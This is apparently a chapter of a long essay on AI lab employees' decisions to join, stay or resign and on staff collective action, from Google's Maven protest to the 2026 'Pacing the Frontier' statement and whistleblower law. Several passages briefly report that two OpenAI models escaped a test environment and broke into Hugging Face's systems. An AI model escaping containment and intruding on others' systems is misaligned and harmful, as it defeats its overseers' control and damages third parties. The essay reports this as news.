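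Neither company commented at first. Anthropic then defended its safeguards, and on 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger much more than about what to do. Coxon had suggested a ban, while Amodei had published an essay the day before calling for pacing that "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic would still be one of the companies deciding how fast to go, which was a large part of Coxon's objection.

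### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, and stayed in his job. The only reason he gave in that reply for staying was his belief that Anthropic "is trying its best", though he admitted that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger has a reason to stay, since his job is to look for the missing plan. If he left, the company would presumably still train its models, and someone else would be responsible for finding out whether they could be trusted. Carlsmith had named Hubinger as one of the people whose work at Anthropic seemed right to Carlsmith. But "trying its best" is a judgement of Anthropic's character, and it leaves open how bad things would have to get before trying was no longer enough.

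Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to oversee AI, also agreed, speaking for himself and not the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the fear were just a story told to recruits, we would expect senior employees to be less concerned, because they know more about how things work. But the pattern could also arise because worried people are more likely to be promoted at Anthropic, or because people become worried after years of working with worried colleagues.

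Nolan also reports Marks as saying that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Marks said the companies carry on because they face commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead. That explains what the companies do, but an employee needs a further reason to take part. Marks's work on oversight suggests one, though he may also have had others, including the ordinary reasons people stay in jobs they like.

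Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Marks had, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said that the laboratories should slow down. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts, with people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those who had spoken out after Coxon. The week made it much safer for staff who were already worried to say so, but their statements were a poor guide to how many of their colleagues disagreed.

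The public case against alarm came mostly from outside the companies. Marcus made it on his blog, and Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. The clearest defence of something like the normal-technology view by a senior employee came earlier, from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity's existence were "complete B.S." He has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers achieved by improving one design after another. LeCun expects AI to surpass people eventually, so he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about control. He left Meta to pursue a different approach to AI at his own start-up.

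Staff who see AI as ordinary software may have little reason to publish anything like Carlsmith's essay, since nobody expects employees of an ordinary software company to explain why they haven't resigned. An OpenAI engineer who thinks the talk of extinction is silly can ignore it, and calling it silly in public would start an argument with the company's chief scientist.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh had accepted Anthropic's founding argument but came to think it was distorting the company's judgement. He joined in October 2024, first trained models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, he wrote that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

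Zarkesh was drawn to Anthropic by the belief, which he thinks is sincere, that the world is safer if the people who build AGI understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who believes this about Anthropic has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so each compromise that preserves its lead looks like a way to protect the world. He gradually became disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make a decision that might cause it to fall behind.

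He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first its leaders weren't sure they should do capabilities research at all. Then they planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually they came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He gives the dropped promise to pause as one example of competition weakening a safety policy.

The second half of the argument is that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, and that justification weakens as its staff think better of OpenAI. Altruistic people may feel this incentive most strongly, because they have the most to lose from discovering that their work did harm. Zarkesh describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable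 with your own actions".

The invented figures used earlier for a race between a careful and a careless company show how much can depend on the opinion of a rival. There, racing made the careful company ten percentage points likelier to win, but that wasn't worth the two points of risk it added by hurrying everyone. The sum assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe if the careful company won and 20% if its rival did. Now suppose its staff think the rival would bring a 40% chance:

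0.1 × (40 − 10) = 3 points of risk avoided, against 2 points added.

Racing looks right once the estimate for the rival passes 30%, even though the company's own work is no safer than before. Nobody can measure the true figure, and people who would have to rethink their careers if it were 25% are poorly placed to estimate it.

Zarkesh blames Anthropic for speeding up the race in three ways. It advanced the state of the art itself. Chinese companies learned from its models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. And it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He thinks its hostility towards rivals and China has also made cooperation harder, which matters more now that several companies say they want to slow down together. Any agreement on pace would leave room for judgement calls, and each company would have to trust the others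 to respect the agreement's purpose.

Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish figures on how well its base models predict text. AI companies normally guard such figures closely. He calls the decision an olive branch, though he concedes that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on these figures because it would do well under one. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report on the letter, adds that he thought Amodei had dismissed the disclosure in a single sentence. He wanted Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, and he urged his former colleagues to meet people at other companies.

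His diagnosis has some support. Two months earlier, Coxon had complained of excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China from a different part of the company, but he did so very publicly, so the two accounts may not be independent. Anthropic's distrust could also be both a bias and deserved. Amodei and his co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and Leike and Kokotajlo later left it with complaints that would worry any competitor. According to IT之家, Zarkesh accepted that the distrust had historical reasons.

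The same suspicion applies to Zarkesh himself. Over three months he had, by his count, hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, and he came away surer that he had been right to leave. Someone who has just given up a job at Anthropic also has a reason to want that conclusion. On a standard four-year schedule, he would have left with more than half of his first award unvested. He says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, which is plausible, but he may still not see all of it.

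He doesn't think Anthropic should close. He credits it with alignment research, help with regulation and some real sacrifices, including delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He wants the company to justify its existence in a way that doesn't depend on its rivals being untrustworthy.

### The same fear, different decisions

Carlsmith, Hubinger and Coxon all thought that AI might well kill everyone and that the company they worked for had no adequate answer. Carlsmith joined, Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Carlsmith shared Coxon's objection that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. So we can't predict whether someone will join, stay or leave just from knowing that she holds the catastrophic-potential view.

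Their jobs explain part of the difference. Carlsmith writes guidance on how Claude should behave and Hubinger looks for ways to align it, so each can believe that his own work reduces the danger even if the company increases it. Coxon made models more powerful, so his only defence was that Anthropic had to stay ahead of someone worse, and he stopped accepting that. Zarkesh, who had trained models and then run research infrastructure, was in much the same position.

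The pattern has exceptions. Sharma did safety research and left. The Anthropic employee who estimated a roughly 25% chance that their work was a horrible mistake did capabilities work and stayed. Leike left one company's safety team to join another's. People's decisions also depend on how much they trust their employer compared with its rivals, whether they think they could do more good elsewhere, and how much they mind taking part in something they consider wrong. The Next Web describes Coxon and Hubinger as reaching opposite conclusions about the same argument, that nobody can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever worries least.

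### Who is missing from these accounts

Everyone described here either published their reasons or talked to a reporter, which few people do when they change jobs. Most people who leave Anthropic or OpenAI at most announce a new job and say they will miss their colleagues. Some may have left out of fear and kept quiet because of an exit agreement, unsold shares or friends who still work there. Others probably left for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute.

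Public resignation letters can give a badly distorted picture of why people leave, because some people are more likely to publish their reasons than others. Suppose 1,000 people leave AI companies, 20 of them because they fear a catastrophe. If half of those 20 publish their reasons, and one in a hundred of the others do, about ten letters will cite catastrophe and about ten will cite something else. A reader would conclude that fear drives half of all departures, when the true figure is 2%. If frightened people have more to lose by speaking, the letters could instead understate how many leave out of fear.

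People who publish their reasons for joining are just as unrepresentative. Carlsmith is a philosopher who had written about AI risk for years and felt he owed readers an explanation. An engineer who accepted an offer over a weekend, because the salary was good and a friend worked there, would probably never write down those reasons and might make up better-sounding ones if asked.

The people hardest to find are those who never applied. Some believed Anthropic's warnings and went to work on something else, while others dismissed the warnings as science fiction and took jobs in fields such as banking. Both groups are directly relevant to whether a company's description of itself changes who works there. A researcher could use public career records to find people who left quietly and ask them why, but nobody keeps a list of people who considered applying and decided against it.

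## Collective action by staff

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The economist Albert Hirschman would have called the signature "voice" and the resignation "exit". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave or complain in the hope of changing it. Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives complaints time to work.

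Managers have more reason to listen to complaints if they think the people complaining might leave. But the people who care most, and who are the best advocates, are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was parents who move their children to private schools and stop fighting to improve the public ones. Suppose 100 of an AI company's 1,000 employees object to a plan. If 60 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who don't object, a later protest letter can get at most 40 signatures. Fast growth has a similar effect. If all 100 stay while the company grows to 5,000, and none of the new staff object, the objectors fall from 10% of the workforce to 2%.

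### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help drone operators identify what was in their footage. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, petitioned their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to end the company's part in it, and about a dozen later resigned. The petition, quoted in Software Ethics Casebook, also called for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

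On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. This was a financial sacrifice, because although executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Staff had outside help, since the press had exposed the contract, which Google had tried to conceal, and more than 700 academics had written their own letter.

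Google made no promise that June to refuse other military work. It soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, then removed that pledge in February 2025. The protesters changed what Google did for several years, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the Pentagon's Maven work, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

### The letter that brought Altman back

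In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman with barely any explanation. About 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

No other staff protest at an AI company has won so much so quickly, and Hirschman's theory explains why. The threat to leave was credible because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted one. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credits that guarantee with forcing the board to act. The victory was not Microsoft's alone, though, because Nadella's offer would have frightened nobody if hundreds of staff had not seemed ready to accept it.

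The signatures may also overstate how strongly people felt. Staff had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. With nine in ten colleagues signing, anyone who didn't sign also stood out. Nine people who had written an OpenAI paper on interpreting models still worked there, and only five of them signed. People closer to safety research may have been less keen, but nine people are too few to show it.

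OpenAI's staff used their power to defend a chief executive against a board whose legal duty was to the non-profit's mission. In their letter, they complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if AI has the potential to cause a catastrophe. The largest protest in OpenAI's history protected the company from its own overseers, which is a reason for caution for any employee who hopes that her colleagues will one day stop something dangerous.

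### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Leaving usually frees people to complain, as it did the parents in Hirschman's example. But until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a secret agreement not to criticise the company. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released most former staff from them. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

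In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn". Eleven of them were from OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill). They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to regulators and the public, allow open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets, and not retaliate against people who speak out.

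Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, which suggests they thought signing was risky. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. It had begun to abandon its exit agreements before the letter came out, so Piper's reporting and the anger that followed probably did more to bring about that change. The next year, California's legislature enacted a narrower version of some of the signers' other requests.

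Former staff then tried to influence OpenAI through the state. In April 2025 more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. According to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, they argued from charity law that the non-profit owed a duty to the public and would breach that duty by giving up control of AGI. Twelve former employees had made a similar case to a federal court less than two weeks earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson said that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic, but the organisers replied that none of the nine did.

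In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Elon Musk was suing over the same restructuring, and a coalition of Californian charities and unions had also objected, so it's impossible to say how much the nine former employees influenced the decision. They knew the company from inside, and several had joined because of the mission they accused it of abandoning. But the attorneys general could block the restructuring, and OpenAI needed their approval to collect all of a $40 billion investment.

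### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The Decoder counted about 225 signers. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March nearly 900 people had signed. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

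The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A public list of names makes it easier for people to act together because each can see that others will too.

Collective action by staff did not keep the companies united. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed its own deal. Its head of hardware and robotics resigned, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,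 a Californian court found one such designation unconstitutional in August, but an appeals court upheld another in September.

In April, more than 560 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The Pentagon's classified networks are cut off from the internet, so the signers feared that harmful uses could go on without Google's staff knowing. The number of signers later reached about a thousand, roughly 0.5% of the parent company's workforce and a tenth of the share that had opposed Maven. Google agreed to the work anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

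Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees what had changed in eight years. After Maven, Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This made organising harder, and some staff had never heard of the new letter. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. Rivals had also accepted similar terms, so Google no longer looked unusual.

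Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass surveillance of Americans, while Google's contract lacked even that guarantee. He noted that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee. OpenAI had faced stronger protest than Google, which may have helped secure the guarantee, but much of that protest came from customers rather than staff.

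### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was the first large staff statement about the speed of AI development itself. The signers warned that AI might start to improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

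The statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the statement to the alarm that followed the disclosure.

The list grew quickly. On 28 July, the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) copied 1,134 entries, including Coxon's, in *Pacing the Frontier*. Two days later the total had passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Willison later recorded 1,324.

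Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate of each company's share, based on first-day signatures and LinkedIn headcounts. It gave 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. At first sight this supports Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff take the stakes more seriously than OpenAI's. But LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the 4,000 or so reported elsewhere, perhaps because anyone can list the company as an employer. The number of signers from OpenAI eventually reached 394. Out of 4,000 people, that is almost 10%, about the same share as at Anthropic. (OpenAI has been growing, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.)

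Staff took little risk with their employers by signing the statement. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both companies endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. In Hirschman's terms, staff were using voice to influence the US government, with management's approval. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly one in four, stayed anonymous.

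Agreement on that scale required softer wording, and Nate Soares complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and right, because people could sign without endorsing any particular account of the danger.

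So far the petition's visible results are mostly statements by executives. Within two months, the heads of several leading companies said they favoured slowing down. The petition may not have been the cause, since Altman told reporters the day after its publication that he had already raised the subject with White House officials, and the Hugging Face breach would have alarmed executives anyway. The petition may matter more for what staff learned about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate.

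### What each demand assumes

| Action | Signers | Demand | View it needs | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 (5% of staff) | No military AI | Normal technology | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | About 700 (90%) | Altman back, board out | Neither | Altman returned and most of the board left |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 | Freedom to raise concerns | Either | California protected some staff |
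| Letter to attorneys general, 2025 | Over 30, nine of them former OpenAI staff | Keep the non-profit in control | Either | The non-profit kept control |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 900 | No mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Normal technology | OpenAI signed, then promised changes |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | About 1,000 (0.5%) | No classified military work | Normal technology | Google signed |
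| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,324 (roughly 2% to 10%, by company) | Tools to slow AI development | Catastrophic potential | Companies endorsed it |

Someone can see AI as an ordinary technology, like radar, and still oppose autonomous weapons, because the danger is in how an army uses a system that works as intended. That is why engineers at Google could protest in 2018, when hardly anyone there was worrying about superintelligence at work. Tools to slow AI development make much less sense if AI is ordinary, because if it will take decades to spread and ordinary safeguards will hold, society already has time to adjust.

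The line between the two views isn't always sharp. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, explained her signature on *Pacing the Frontier* by saying that if AI will be "as transformational as electricity", we should be deliberate about how we introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of a normal technology. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for an option to slow down, and someone who thinks a runaway acceleration is unlikely might still want that option in case it happens.

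Whistleblower protection is the demand with the widest support. Some who signed "A Right to Warn" feared extinction, but an engineer who discovers that her company has hidden a data leak needs the same protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend it. A worried employee who wants allies among colleagues who find talk of doom silly would probably do best to start with this demand.

### What the law protects

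California's Senate Bill 53 has protected some AI workers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

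The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or an ordinary product engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees are protected when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not when they tell a journalist, post on X or sign an open letter. The danger they report must also meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out most of the harms that Zoë Hitzig feared from advertising. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers, including contractors, who report substantial dangers, even ones that no law forbids.

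A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 fell within these gaps. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, and the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI stood by its decision (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

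In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. Both said they had followed the rules in force at the time, which were changing during the investigation. Wang said that an IT failure had left an executive's emails in her inbox, and that when she opened a sensitive one, she reported doing so within minutes.

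Outsiders can't tell whose account is accurate. If the three researchers are right, SB 53 may not have helped them much, because sharing information with an outside evaluator is not a report to the attorney general. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings could frighten their former colleagues, who don't know exactly what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "AI is not a normal technology, and OpenAI is not a normal company," but they mostly asked for things that would be sensible at a chemical plant, such as embedded outside auditors, clear rules for working with them, and freedom to raise concerns. Wang, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and, according to the letter, coined the term "pacing", no longer worked at OpenAI ten weeks after the company endorsed that statement.

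### Influence as a reason to stay

People who worry about their company's work often say they stay because they can influence it from inside. The cases give this claim some support. Staff probably ended Google's part in Maven, and Altman might not have returned without them. They also helped make OpenAI's military deal embarrassing enough to renegotiate. But no staff protest has yet stopped an AI company from training a more powerful model, which is what an employee who fears extinction would most want to stop. OpenAI's two-week halt in August is the closest to an exception, but it followed the Hugging Face breach.

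When staff succeeded, someone with power usually wanted the same result. Microsoft wanted Altman's team kept together, and the attorneys general could refuse OpenAI's restructuring. Google's staff acted almost alone in April 2026, and they lost. Staff efforts can still help, since a regulator may need insiders to explain what is going on. But an employee estimating her own influence shouldn't take credit for the whole result.

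Employees can sometimes be heard after they leave, too. Former employees wrote much of "A Right to Warn" and took OpenAI's restructuring to the attorneys general, and they could speak more freely because they had left. But they could no longer threaten to leave, which is the main advantage of staying. That threat may be getting weaker. OpenAI has grown from about 770 people to several thousand, so a letter with 90% support would now need thousands of signatures. Managers also have less reason to worry about staff who threaten to stop writing code when models write most of it.

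Open letters also don't show the influence staff have in private. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports on internal Slack messages from a dispute in which staff prevailed over OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. People tend to write open letters after quieter methods have failed, so if managers often give way in internal disputes like this one, a list of public protests understates staff influence. But private complaints may have failed just as often as they succeeded.

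Hirschman knew how easily this reasoning can keep people from leaving. He discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. The officials could tell themselves that the worse the policy became, the more the government needed them. Hirschman didn't think they were simply wrong, because in a real crisis it might matter a great deal who took part in the decisions. But people who reason this way find more reason to stay after each bad decision, so they can never conclude that they should leave.

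An engineer who stays to influence the company can guard against this by naming the decision she hopes to change, the colleagues who would sign a letter with her, and the date by which she expects a result. She also needs to be willing to resign, and her managers need to know it. If most of her wealth is in unvested shares and she has never disagreed with them in writing, they have little reason to think she would resign.
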